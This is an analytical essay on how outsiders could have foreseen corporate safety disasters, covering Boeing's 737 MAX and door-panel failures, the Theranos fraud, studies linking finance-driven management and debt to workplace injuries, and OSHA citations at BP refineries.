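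It is less clear how far the rules were to blame. The FAA's internal review, drafted in February 2019, found that Boeing had complied with the regulations on MCAS. The committee's staff concluded that the regulations must be inadequate, because an aircraft that complied with them had crashed twice. They thought that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft, instead of a variant of a 1967 design, might have exposed the danger. Experts told a special committee set up by the Transportation Department that this would not have made the MAX safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called the experts' view "utterly incorrect".

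Boeing replied the same day, according to Xinhua's *Boeing responds to House committee report on 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing (2020) said that it had cooperated fully, was strengthening its safety culture, and had adopted many of the inquiries' recommendations. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, a spokesman said that the company had learned "many hard lessons" from the crashes and from its own mistakes. Boeing also made changes that amounted to a concession. The revised MCAS compares readings from both vanes and activates only once, and in January 2020 Boeing recommended the simulator training that it had spent years avoiding.

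### The door panel and the courts

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. All 177 people aboard survived. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's Renton factory had removed the panel to allow a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the accident on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and also faulted the FAA's supervision of the company.

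Public reports of manufacturing problems, a poor guide to the MCAS crashes, gave good warning of this failure. The 2015 settlement concerned factory discipline. In 2019 the US Air Force twice stopped accepting Boeing tanker aircraft because workers had left debris inside, and that December Pierson told Congress about conditions at Renton. In February 2020 Boeing found debris in the fuel tanks of dozens of undelivered MAX aircraft. In 2023 it disclosed badly fitted brackets and wrongly drilled holes in fuselages from its main supplier. Someone who had followed these reports had good reason to expect another manufacturing error to reach an airline.

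Observers would have had trouble judging how much worse Boeing was than Airbus, because regulators and reporters examined Boeing far more closely after 2019 and were therefore more likely to find its defects. The public record also didn't show which part would fail or whether anyone would die.

The panel failed two days before Boeing's criminal settlement with the Justice Department was due to expire. In January 2021 the department had charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Most of the money was compensation for airlines. The department also prosecuted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022. In May 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A federal judge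 rejected the deal that December.

Under a new agreement with the Justice Department in May 2025, Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion and avoid prosecution. The judge criticised the agreement but dismissed the case in November 2025. Some of the victims' families asked an appeals court to intervene, but at the start of 2026 Boeing had no criminal conviction over either crash.

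## Theranos before its collapse

Theranos was private and, unlike Boeing, did not publish its accounts. Boeing's aircraft had to pass federal certification before they carried passengers, but Theranos began testing patients' blood in September 2013 with its own machine, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not cleared. Outsiders had to judge the company mostly by its own statements, and several of the most important were false.

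### What Theranos sold and what it did

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003. She promised fast, cheap and accurate tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, instead of the tubes that laboratories usually draw from a vein. Ramesh Balwani, her romantic partner, joined in 2009 and became its president. When Theranos opened its first testing centres in Walgreens pharmacies, a Wall Street Journal article that Holmes had approved credited it with devices that "automate and miniaturize more than 1,000 laboratory tests".

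Theranos only ever used its own machine, the Edison, for 12 kinds of test, according to *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the opinion in which a federal appeals court upheld the fraud convictions of Holmes and Balwani. Theranos ran the other tests on other companies' machines, some of which it had modified. Those machines needed more blood than a finger prick provides. Former employees said the laboratory diluted the samples to make up the volume, Lagasse reported for Healthcare Finance News.

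Diluting a sample magnifies measurement errors. If a machine's readings can be off by 2 units either way, a sample with a true value of 100 will read between 98 and 102. Diluted to a fifth of its strength, the same sample will read between 18 and 22, and multiplying by five to correct for the dilution gives a result between 90 and 110.

Blood from a pricked finger also differs from vein blood because it is mixed with tissue fluid, as Norman Paradis, who had worked on new medical tests, explained in Scientific American's *The Rise and Fall of Theranos*. Small molecules such as glucose pass easily between blood and tissue fluid, so people with diabetes can test their glucose with a finger prick. Proteins and fats do not pass easily, so their measured levels can vary from one prick to the next.

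Theranos gave patients wrong results about serious conditions. One woman's results indicated that she would miscarry, though her pregnancy was healthy. Another woman was wrongly told that she had HIV, and a man's results pointed to late-stage prostate cancer that he did not have. In March 2016 Theranos voided all 50,000 to 60,000 results that the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015. In its own review, the company could not establish how many patients had been affected.

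### The public signs, from 2013 to 2015

The earliest sign was visible in the pharmacies. Theranos's website described drawing blood from a vein as "uncommon". *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar, 2023), the prosecutors' account of the trial evidence, reports that Theranos drew blood that way from at least 40% of its Walgreens patients throughout 2014. A reporter who asked 20 departing customers would have expected about eight to have had blood drawn from a vein, compared with about two if "uncommon" meant one in ten. The reporter would not have learned which machine did the testing, but would have learned that Theranos was failing to deliver the one thing that set it apart, blood tests from a finger prick.

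Hardly anyone except Walgreens counted how often Theranos drew customers' blood from a vein instead of a finger. One investor, the managing partner of a healthcare fund, tried the service and had blood drawn from a vein. Holmes and Balwani told him that Theranos had still run the test on its own device.

Journalists had trouble getting an explanation of the technology. Holmes told The New Yorker in December 2014 that Theranos was protecting itself from competitors. That was a reasonable excuse for not describing the machine's chemistry, but Theranos could have published data on the machine's accuracy without revealing how it worked, by splitting blood samples with a conventional laboratory and reporting both sets of results.

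In early 2015, *Stealth research* (Ioannidis, 2015), an article in the Journal of the American Medical Association, noted that newspapers and business magazines had covered Theranos widely but medical journals had not. John Ioannidis, a well-known scientist at Stanford, had searched PubMed, an index of medical research, on January 5 and found only two papers with Theranos employees among the authors, neither of which was informative about the company. He wrote that such secrecy "creates total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted". He did not claim that the device failed, and he allowed that the ideas behind it might be brilliant.

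Theranos's lawyers contacted Ioannidis to seek a retraction. They also suggested that he write a paper with Holmes arguing that FDA clearance was the best possible evidence for a blood test, according to *Meet the Professor Who Was the First to Question Theranos' Research* (Keown, 2017). He declined. If Theranos had good unpublished data, it could have shown him that instead.

In May 2015 Eleftherios Diamandis, who ran clinical biochemistry at a Toronto hospital, published a journal critique arguing that most of Theranos's claims were exaggerated and that nobody independent had evaluated its system. The journal's editor, Mario Plebani, supported him in an editorial. Dark Daily, a news service for laboratory managers, collected these doubts in an article published before the scandal broke. The article also quoted Matthew Herper of Forbes, who became more confident in the company after interviewing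 Holmes and three of her business partners, but wrote, "I still have no idea how Theranos' technology works."

By then the FDA had cleared one Theranos test, for herpes. Paradis noted that this test only detects whether antibodies are present, which is easier than measuring how much of a substance the blood contains. Having only one cleared test was a weak warning sign, because the FDA had long let laboratories use tests they designed themselves without clearance. The FDA did not think this exemption covered Theranos and told Holmes so in letters in late 2013 and 2014, according to RAPS (2018), an association for specialists in medical regulation. If those letters had been public, the missing clearances would have been much more worrying.

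The board, another visible oddity, consisted mainly of former diplomats and military men, including former Secretary of State George Shultz, and had no expert in laboratory testing. Paradis and John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who later exposed the company, both listed this as a warning sign, but only after the collapse. A board without laboratory experts is less able to notice a failing laboratory, but its membership doesn't show whether a machine works.

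Theranos's lack of publications was the best of these warning signs, because anyone could check for it before the harm became known and it bore directly on whether the tests worked. It did less to distinguish Theranos from other health start-ups, since a later study of 47 highly valued ones, described by Healthcare Dive, found that few had published much evidence. Theranos was already sending results to patients, which should have worried people more.

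### Why the doubts carried little weight

Outsiders had reasonable grounds to trust Theranos. Walgreens had chosen it as a partner, the Cleveland Clinic had announced a collaboration with it, and most press coverage was admiring. Outsiders could naturally assume that a national pharmacy chain had checked Theranos's blood-testing machine.

Walgreens had checked Theranos's technology less thoroughly than it seemed. In April 2010 Holmes sent it reports that she described as independent evaluations by Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough, but Theranos had written them and Holmes had added the companies' logos herself. Pfizer had found Theranos's claims "not believable". Johns Hopkins, whose review Holmes cited in her defence, had relied on information from Theranos and never validated the device. In 2013, when Walgreens executives gave blood for a demonstration, Theranos displayed its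 own device but ran the samples on another company's machine.

Daniel Mosley, who invested in 2014, described the supposed Pfizer report as the most extensive evidence he had that the technology was reliable. A call to Pfizer would probably have shown that the report was not Pfizer's. Each new backer took some reassurance from the earlier ones, so a long list of partners added much less independent evidence than it seemed to.

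Records held by regulators would have helped little. Arizona inspected the company's Scottsdale laboratory in April 2015 and found four deficiencies, according to a teaching presentation from LSU Health Sciences Center. They included missing validation data for three instruments and humidity outside the permitted range. An outsider who obtained those findings would have seen a careless laboratory but no sign that the company's central claim was false. The most useful document was a letter to regulators dated September 23, 2015, in which Theranos (2015) listed the tests it had run on its own device. The company marked the letter confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests.

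The best way for outsiders to check Theranos was to buy its tests. In March 2016 researchers at the Mount Sinai medical school published a study in which healthy volunteers had their blood tested by Theranos and two large competitors. More of the Theranos results fell outside the normal range than the competitors' results. Paradis cautioned that nobody knew which machines had produced the Theranos results, so the study could not show whether the Edison was at fault. This hardly mattered to patients, since the results were equally unreliable either way. Theranos had been selling tests to the public for more than two years by then, and a similar study in 2014 could have revealed the problem much earlier.

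### What employees knew

By the launch date in September 2013, Theranos had not validated any test on its own device for use on patients. Several scientists resigned. Surekha Gangakhedkar, a long-serving Theranos scientist, testified that Holmes said she had promised to deliver to Walgreens and did not have much choice.

Erika Cheung worked in the laboratory from October 2013 to April 2014 and saw the Edison fail its quality-control checks alarmingly often. In these checks, staff test a sample whose value they already know, and a wrong result means they should not trust the machine's results for patients. Tyler Shultz, a colleague and George Shultz's grandson, took similar concerns to Holmes in early 2014. Balwani replied with an email that belittled Shultz's grasp of mathematics, according to Dark Daily (2022), and Shultz resigned.

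Shultz also warned his grandfather, who stayed loyal to Holmes. In 2014 Shultz complained under an alias to New York officials that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed checks, according to Longreads (2016). The officials ran a proficiency-testing programme, in which laboratories analyse identical samples so that an outside body can compare their results. The complaint reached the right kind of regulator more than a year before the scandal, but patients could not see it, and Theranos went on testing them.

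Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, resigned in November 2014 because he felt pressure to vouch for results he did not trust. Theranos replaced him with Balwani's dermatologist, who spent about ten hours on the job over the next year.

Employees had good reason to keep quiet. *4 red flags that signaled Theranos' downfall*, Relihan's account of a talk by Carreyrou, reports that Holmes made employees sign strict confidentiality agreements and pursued former employees in court. The public could have obtained the records of any lawsuits, but a company with real trade secrets might also sue people who left. In May 2015 Balwani named Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff to Holmes as Carreyrou's likely sources, and the company threatened to sue them. Holmes also tried to stop Carreyrou's story, and later testified that she regretted how aggressive she had been.

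### The newspaper report and the inspection

On October 15, 2015, The Wall Street Journal published Carreyrou's first investigation, *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology*. It quoted a former senior employee who said that Theranos was routinely using the Edison for only 15 tests in December 2014. If the later court evidence is right, even that number was too high. Carreyrou also reported on internal emails and an employee's complaint that Theranos had withheld test results that cast doubt on the Edison's precision. His sources could describe what had happened in the laboratory, which added to Ioannidis's earlier finding that evidence was missing.

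The FDA and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees blood-testing laboratories, made unannounced visits in August and September 2015, before the newspaper report appeared, so the report cannot have prompted them. In its letter of March 18, 2016, CMS (2016) called its inspection a "recertification and complaint survey", meaning it combined a routine renewal with an inquiry into a complaint. Cheung had written to the agency more than a year after leaving the company. Weiss reported in Entrepreneur that an unnamed former employee had alleged to CMS that managers told staff to keep using the technology although its results varied radically within a day.

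CMS found five serious deficiencies and judged that the one in haematology (the testing of blood cells and clotting) put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Groden (2016) reported in *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* that 81 patients had received haematology results without adequate quality control over six months. CMS also cited the laboratory for having no quality-control procedure for the Edison before May 15, 2014, about eight months after the Walgreens launch.

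The finding also let outsiders compare Theranos with other laboratories for the first time. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reported that only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories surveyed had a haematology deficiency of this kind. A patient in 2014 could not have known that Theranos would be among the worst 1%.

Theranos replied that CMS had made no findings on several allegations in the press, including that dilution caused inaccurate results. Holmes blamed poor laboratory practice rather than the Edison device. But Kingshuk Das, her new laboratory director, reviewed the data for the company's response to CMS and concluded that the device was "unsuitable for clinical use". Holmes conceded at her trial that the inspection had vindicated the quality-control concerns that Cheung and Shultz raised in 2014.

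### Cost pressure or fraud

Theranos often ran short of money. In 2009 it could barely pay its staff until Balwani guaranteed a multimillion-dollar line of credit. It had no revenue in 2012 or 2013 and lost $149 million over the two years. By November 2013 it was spending up to $2 million a week and had about $15 million left, which would last less than two months at that rate.

The Walgreens launch added a deadline, because Walgreens had made its next payment conditional on opening by September 2013. SEC Actions' *SEC Disrupts the Disrupters* reports that Theranos had persuaded a pharmacy chain to pay part of a $100 million "innovation fee" early. Up to this point Theranos resembles the other firms. Like the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, it went ahead without passing the test that mattered, when delay would have been expensive.

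Cost pressure explains much less of Theranos's later conduct. Between late 2013 and early 2015 the company raised hundreds of millions of dollars, which could have paid for proper validation or a switch to conventional testing, but Holmes kept making false claims. In June 2014 she told Fortune that Theranos did not buy analysers from other companies. After Carreyrou's article she said on live television that every test Theranos offered could run on its own device, though by then the company was not using the device for any of them.

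Carreyrou thinks Holmes and Balwani really tried to build the machine and committed fraud by claiming they had succeeded. His view fits the evidence better than the idea that they planned to deceive people from the start, though the false logos of 2010 show that the lying began years before the launch. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, could not agree on three other investor charges, and acquitted her on the charges involving patients. A separate jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts, including those involving patients. In December 2025, the appeals court refused to rehear the case, according to an appendix filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2026).

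Theranos is a poor example of cost pressure making a working operation unsafe, because the Edison never worked well enough to begin with. BP's refinery ran for years between disasters, and the 737 MAX usually landed safely, so an outsider who tested either on an ordinary day would probably have found nothing wrong. The Edison was faulty every day, and an outsider might have discovered this by buying a few hundred blood tests.

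The Theranos case is more useful for judging a company that makes large claims and refuses independent checks. Boeing had some of the same problem, since it kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Outsiders mostly had to interpret incomplete information about BP and PG&E, but with Theranos they also needed a way to test the company's claims without its help.

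## Finance-led management and shareholder payouts as explanations

Theranos never had profits to share, but BP, PG&E and Boeing paid their shareholders billions of dollars in the years before their disasters. Many critics think these disasters happened partly because executives who cared about financial returns took over from people who cared about engineering, and because the companies gave shareholders money they should have spent on safety. The evidence that financial targets shaped some dangerous decisions is fairly good, but the evidence that payouts left too little money for safety is much weaker.

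### The argument about Boeing and BP

The Boeing version of this explanation starts in 1997, when the company bought its rival McDonnell Douglas and absorbed many of its executives. The investigative reporter Peter Robison argues for it in *Flying Blind*, his book on the 737 MAX. According to a summary by Fresh Air, a public radio programme that interviewed him, engineers who insisted on quality gave way to managers who prized profit and shareholder value, cut costs, outsourced work, fought unions and co-opted regulators.

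Useem (2019), writing in The Atlantic, put more weight on the executives' distance from Boeing's engineers and on their training. Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001, away from most of its engineers. In 2005 it hired James McNerney, who had run 3M and before that worked at General Electric. He put an MBA with a background in sales, marketing and supply chains in charge of commercial jets. Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace analyst, complained to Useem of "a non-engineer with no technical skills whatsoever at the helm".

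The best evidence that Boeing's culture changed comes from Harry Stonecipher, who led the change. He had been McDonnell Douglas's chief executive before he became a senior executive at Boeing, which he ran from 2003 to 2005. *The forces behind Boeing’s long descent* (Catchpole, 2020) reports that he pushed for an after-tax profit margin of 7%, which Boeing had not reached since the 1970s. In 2004 Stonecipher told the Chicago Tribune that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm".

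In the same interview he called Boeing a great engineering firm, and the more careful accounts allow for both statements. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing 737 MAX* (2024) describes a company that still valued engineering quality but applied stricter financial criteria to it. This claim is more modest than Robison's and fits the record of MCAS better. Boeing's engineers worked on the software for years and some asked the right questions, but the cost of pilot training influenced what the company did with the software.

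Catchpole also traces a chain of events from the merger to the 737 MAX. To save money on the 787, Boeing outsourced critical parts of its development to suppliers, several of which could not do the work. The 787 was three years late and $25 billion over budget. Scott Hamilton, an aerospace consultant, told him that this experience forced Boeing to put new engines on the 737 in 2011 instead of designing a new aircraft. This account plausibly explains the decision to build the MAX, but it does not explain the decision to rely on a single vane.

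Critics of BP tell a similar story about John Browne, its chief executive from 1995 to 2007. Browne bought the American oil companies Amoco and then ARCO, promised investors large savings from the mergers, and held the managers of individual businesses to financial targets. The evidence is more direct than at Boeing, because investigators could trace the 25% cut from the top of the company to particular jobs at Texas City.

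### Engineers who set financial targets

Most of the chief executives did not come from finance, which weakens the explanation that the trouble came from putting finance people in charge. Browne had a physics degree from Cambridge, and his successor, Tony Hayward, had a doctorate in geology. At Boeing, even Stonecipher had studied physics, and Dennis Muilenburg, who ran the company during both MAX crashes, was an aerospace engineer who had spent his whole career there. Geisha Williams, PG&E's chief executive at the time of the 2017 and 2018 fires, had trained as an industrial engineer.

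McNerney is the exception, and an important one, because Boeing launched the MAX and did much of the early work on MCAS while he was in charge. But he handed over to Muilenburg in 2015, before the approval of the stronger MCAS, the request to leave it out of the manual and the certification of the aircraft. In 2016 Muilenburg pledged to double Boeing's profit margins to the mid-teens, and Boeing's leaders committed to returning all of its free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investments) to shareholders.

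Executives with a technical education can evidently still set hard financial targets. An outsider would therefore have learned more from the targets, which companies announce to investors, than from the chief executive's degree. A target gives the size of the improvement and usually a date, but not how managers will meet it. A firm can double its margin by selling better products or by cutting tests.

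### Boeing's payouts, year by year

Boeing returned money to its shareholders through dividends, which are cash paid on each share, and through buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares and leaves the remaining owners with a larger part of the profits. According to Equibles' *BA · Boeing Co · Share Buybacks*, which lists the figures from Boeing's annual filings, the company spent $2.8 billion on buybacks in 2013, $6.0 billion in 2014, $6.8 billion in 2015, $7.0 billion in 2016, $9.2 billion in 2017, $9.0 billion in 2018 and $2.7 billion in 2019. The total is $43.4 billion. William Lazonick, an economist who has long criticised buybacks, put Boeing's dividends over the same years at $17.4 billion.

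All this was public at the time. Fortune (2015) published a Reuters report of that year's total in December. In December 2018, less than two months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing's board approved another $20 billion of buybacks, to start in January 2019 and run for two years. Boeing's shares rose 1.3% on the news, according to HeraldNet. The board shelved the plan after the second crash.

Critics usually compare the $43.4 billion with the $15.7 billion that Boeing spent on research and development. Catchpole specifies that the $15.7 billion was for commercial aircraft. *Boeing’s big buybacks are part of a bigger picture* (Meyer and Murray, 2020) omits that qualification. Boeing also paid for research in its defence business, so the omission makes the contrast look starker than it was.

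A more specific charge is that Boeing paid shareholders with money it had saved by not designing a new aircraft. Lazonick and Mustafa Erdem Sakinç estimated that saving at $7 billion, or about one year's buybacks, as Common Dreams recounts. Company insiders told the Financial Times (2019) that Boeing had used some of the savings to buy back shares. That is probably true, but the timing weakens the idea that buybacks drove the decision. Boeing chose to put new engines on the 737 in August 2011, in the middle of a three-year period in which, according to TickerLeague, it bought back no shares.

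The longer series of buyback figures supports the idea that the merger changed Boeing's habits. Boeing spent about $1.4 billion on buybacks in the eight years from 1989 to 1996, and about $9.1 billion in the four years from 1998 to 2001. But it spent half of the earlier total in 1996, so the change had begun before the merger.

In the same series, Boeing made no buybacks from 2020 to 2025, yet the door panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024. This makes buybacks harder to use as a sign of danger. Years of cost-cutting may already have done the damage, which would be consistent with the thesis. But an outsider who treated the end of the buybacks as good news about safety would have been wrong. Boeing had stopped because it was losing money and carrying heavy debts.

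### Payouts at BP and PG&E

BP's payouts were larger still. In 2004, the year before the Texas City explosion, it paid about $6 billion in dividends and spent more than $7 billion buying back its own shares. The 2002 study of Texas City had recommended an extra $235 million for maintenance, less than 2% of what BP gave its shareholders in 2004. In 2009, the year before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, BP paid about $10 billion in dividends, or $27 million a day. A few days of those dividends would have covered the overrun on the Macondo well, which was tens of millions of dollars over budget.

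PG&E's parent company paid more than $4 billion in dividends in the five years before it suspended them in December 2017. Judge Alsup had these payments in mind when he accused the company of cheating on maintenance. The suspension came 11 months before the Camp Fire. The wear had been visible for decades by then, but suspending the dividend did not lead anyone to inspect the hook.

A regulated utility is a special case because its customers pay through their bills for budgeted work such as tree clearance. If the company does less of this work than budgeted, it can keep some of the difference until the next review. Audits that the commission ordered after the San Bruno explosion, published in 2012, concluded that over about 15 years PG&E had diverted more than $100 million meant for gas safety and operations to other uses, including profits and bonuses. The audits are much better evidence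 than a dividend total because the auditors compared what PG&E had collected for a purpose with what it had spent on it.

### Why a large payout does not show a shortage

Suppose a refinery asks its head office for $10 million to build a flare. The head office has $500 million to spare, but it refuses because the flare will earn nothing, and it pays the $500 million to shareholders. The harm came from the head office's rule for choosing projects, although afterwards it looks as if the shareholders got the flare's money. If the company had cancelled the dividend, the flare would still have failed the same test, and the $500 million would have sat in the bank.

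The payout would be to blame if the head office had promised shareholders a fixed sum and divided what was left among its plants. Boeing's 2016 commitment was not quite like this. Boeing promised shareholders all of its free cash flow, which is what remains after investment, so the promise did not limit investment itself. But it did give executives a reason to make that remainder as large as possible, especially alongside a promise to double margins.

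Avoiding the dangerous choices at Boeing would have cost little compared with the buybacks. The MAX already had a second vane, so comparing the two readings would mostly have required a software change. Even the training penalty in the Southwest contract came to at most about $400 million. Boeing could have afforded a safer MCAS and nearly all of its buybacks. The $43.4 billion might instead have paid for a new aircraft. HeraldNet noted that the $9 billion of buybacks in 2018 nearly matched the roughly $10 billion that analysts expected a new mid-sized jet to cost. That is a serious criticism of Boeing's strategy, but the new jet would have filled a gap in the product range, and its absence did not make the MAX less safe.

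Payouts are also a poor way to identify dangerous firms. The Financial Times observed that many chief executives have chosen buybacks over investment, with encouragement from their investors. Large payouts can also be a sign that a company has enough money for everything it wants to do, including safety.

### Debt, cash and injuries

Researchers have used data on thousands of workplaces to test whether a shortage of money makes firms more dangerous. In the most thorough study, *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics with the accounts of 2,251 listed companies from 2002 to 2009. Their main calculation compared each workplace with itself in different years, so that a sawmill did not look worse than an office merely because its work is more dangerous.

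When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. The average workplace in the sample had about 4.1 injuries per 100 employees, so this is one extra injury a year for about every 430 workers. Injuries that kept people off work rose by 6.5%. Debt predicted injuries in the next two years, but injuries did not predict later debt, which is some evidence that the accidents were not causing the borrowing.

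Cohn and Wardlaw accepted that these figures were not strong evidence of cause, since a badly run firm might both borrow too much and hurt its workers. They therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let firms bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008 credit became scarce, which hurt firms whose loans happened to fall due then. And as oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel to over $130, oil companies had more money for their other businesses. In each case the researchers compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. The results all linked more cash to fewer injuries, and they implied that one standard deviation more cash flow would cut injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test covered only 19 companies.

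Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies that paid higher dividends had fewer injuries, which is evidence against the theory that payouts endanger workers. They interpret a high dividend as a sign that a firm is not short of money. If so, BP should have been among the safer companies.

Cohn and Wardlaw also cite Texas City as an example of cost-cutting pressure, but it is an odd example of a financing constraint. BP could have borrowed or spent almost any amount in 2004, and the refinery was short of money only because BP's executives limited its budget. The study doesn't cover PG&E because it excludes regulated utilities.

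Product defects follow much the same pattern as injuries. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or closer to financial distress, were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Firms with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety gets worse after a company breaks the terms of a loan, because its creditors gain more control over how it is run and push it to cut costs.

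Of the firms examined here, this research best fits Theranos in late 2013, when the company was nearly out of cash, but outsiders could not read its accounts.

### Firms that only just meet their targets

Boeing and BP were not short of cash, so research on financial targets fits their situation better. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared firms that met or barely beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The idea is that a firm that lands exactly on its target is more likely to have strained to get there. The sample covered 868 firms, according to their account in MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), and the injury data ran from 2002 to 2011.

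OHS Insider reported that about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that just met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at other firms. That is about 42 injuries per 1,000 workers instead of 37. The gap was associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Both also occurred at BP's Texas City refinery.

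Caskey and Ozel added in their summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), that the effect was weaker in heavily unionised industries and at firms with a lot of government business, which can lose contracts over a poor safety record. Boeing has strong unions and a large defence business, so an observer relying on the study would have worried about it less than about most companies under the same pressure.

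Attention from the stock market is not always harmful. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts may press a firm to meet its earnings target and also notice when it hurts people. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how close the firm is to missing the target.

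### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines are useful for this question because their accidents are hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the rates of the early 1980s, that would reduce accidents from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The estimate was imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers were good at both profit and safety.

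The link to accidents was strongest at the smaller airlines and was not clear at the largest. Rose suggested that big carriers might find it easier to raise money, or that the FAA might watch them more closely. Either way, her result provides little evidence about a company the size of Boeing or BP.

A later study by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 recorded accidents. It found that accident risk was highest when an airline's profits were very close to its target, according to BYU. For every 10% that an airline's results departed from the target, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. This agrees with Caskey and Ozel's finding on injuries and could explain why earlier studies of airlines, which tested for a linear relationship between finances and safety, had contradicted one another. Madsen warned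 passengers against choosing an airline on this basis because the risk was tiny to begin with.

### Private-equity buyouts and coal mines

Injuries fell after private-equity buyouts, which suggests that finance-led management is not dangerous in itself. If it were, private equity should provide the worst examples, because its firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) traced the workplaces of 244 listed American companies bought out between 1997 and 2007. Their injury rates fell by 11.1% to 15.0% of the earlier level, compared with similar workplaces under other owners. The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth.

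Surprise inspections by OSHA also found fewer violations, which suggested to the researchers that the new owners were not just hiding injuries. Managers said the buyers collected more information about operations, including safety, and watched it more closely. Injuries fell less at companies that took on more debt in the buyout, which fits Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier result. They fell more at companies that had shown signs of short-term pressure while listed, such as shareholders who traded quickly. These companies may have become safer because they no longer had to please the stock market, though Cohn and colleagues called this speculative.

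Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary injuries, mostly sprains, falls and cuts, which are a poor guide to explosions. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) comes closer to the rare accidents that matter here. It covers 4,257 American coal mines, some of which passed from private owners to companies listed on the stock market. Federal inspectors grade each safety violation by how likely it is to cause an accident. After a mine became part of a listed company, violations unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, deaths rose about fourfold relative to the sample average, and miners produced 13.2% more coal per hour. Gilje and Wittry found no sign that listed companies took more of the risks most likely to cause an accident. The extra risk was of the kind that usually does no harm, like starting up a tower with the liquid above the range of the gauge.

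The paper had not been peer reviewed, and deaths in mines are rare enough for a few bad accidents to move the average. Companies also did not choose which mines to buy at random, although safety had not been getting worse at these mines before they were bought. The timing makes the result more convincing, because the whole effect came from years when coal prices were falling. An owner who manages the mine knows when a bad year is due to the price of coal. Distant shareholders cannot easily tell bad luck from bad management, so a hired manager has more reason to make up the loss by pushing production.

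Gilje and Wittry also studied mines that ended up much further from their inspectors after the federal mine regulator closed or moved an inspection office. Violations and output both rose at mines owned by listed companies, but the added distance had no effect on either at privately owned mines.

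## Regulatory citations as predictors of disaster

Citations are one of the few safety records that outsiders can look up for each company, so they seem an obvious way to predict which one will have the next disaster. BP looks like the best example. In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that two BP refineries accounted for 97% of the "flagrant" violations OSHA had found at American refineries over nearly three years.

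### What the 97% counted

The figure came from data the Center obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. From June 2007 to February 2010, OSHA inspected or began inspecting 55 refineries in a national programme, and ran a separate inspection at Texas City. It issued 862 citations to BP's refineries in Texas City and Toledo, Ohio, of which 829 were for wilful violations, meaning intentional disregard of safety or plain indifference to it. All other refiners together had 22 wilful violations. Nearly all of BP's citations were under the process safety rule, so they concerned the risk of explosions rather than falls.

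Much of the gap comes from the way OSHA counts. It classified 760 of BP's violations as "egregious", which allows it to fine a company for every instance of a violation instead of once. If 40 relief valves lack a required study, OSHA can record one violation or 40. The other refineries had one egregious violation between them, according to StrategicRISK's *Safety inspectors cite two BP refineries 760 times for safety violations*. Without its egregious violations, BP had 102 citations, compared with 127 for Sunoco, 119 for ConocoPhillips and 101 for Citgo. The figure of 102 understates BP's total, because OSHA would still have cited the hazards behind the egregious violations if it had counted them in the usual way. Even so, 69 of the 102 were wilful, a more serious charge, compared with eight of Sunoco's 127.

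The 97% also comes mostly from one refinery. In October 2009, OSHA alleged 270 uncorrected hazards at Texas City and 439 new violations, which *BP Faces Record Fine ’05 Refinery Explosion* (Greenhouse, 2009) described as "willful and egregious". Together, these made 709 allegations. The $3 million fine that OSHA proposed at Toledo would cover about 43 more at $70,000 each. The Center's count of 760 therefore almost certainly included the uncorrected hazards, some of which OSHA had counted twice.

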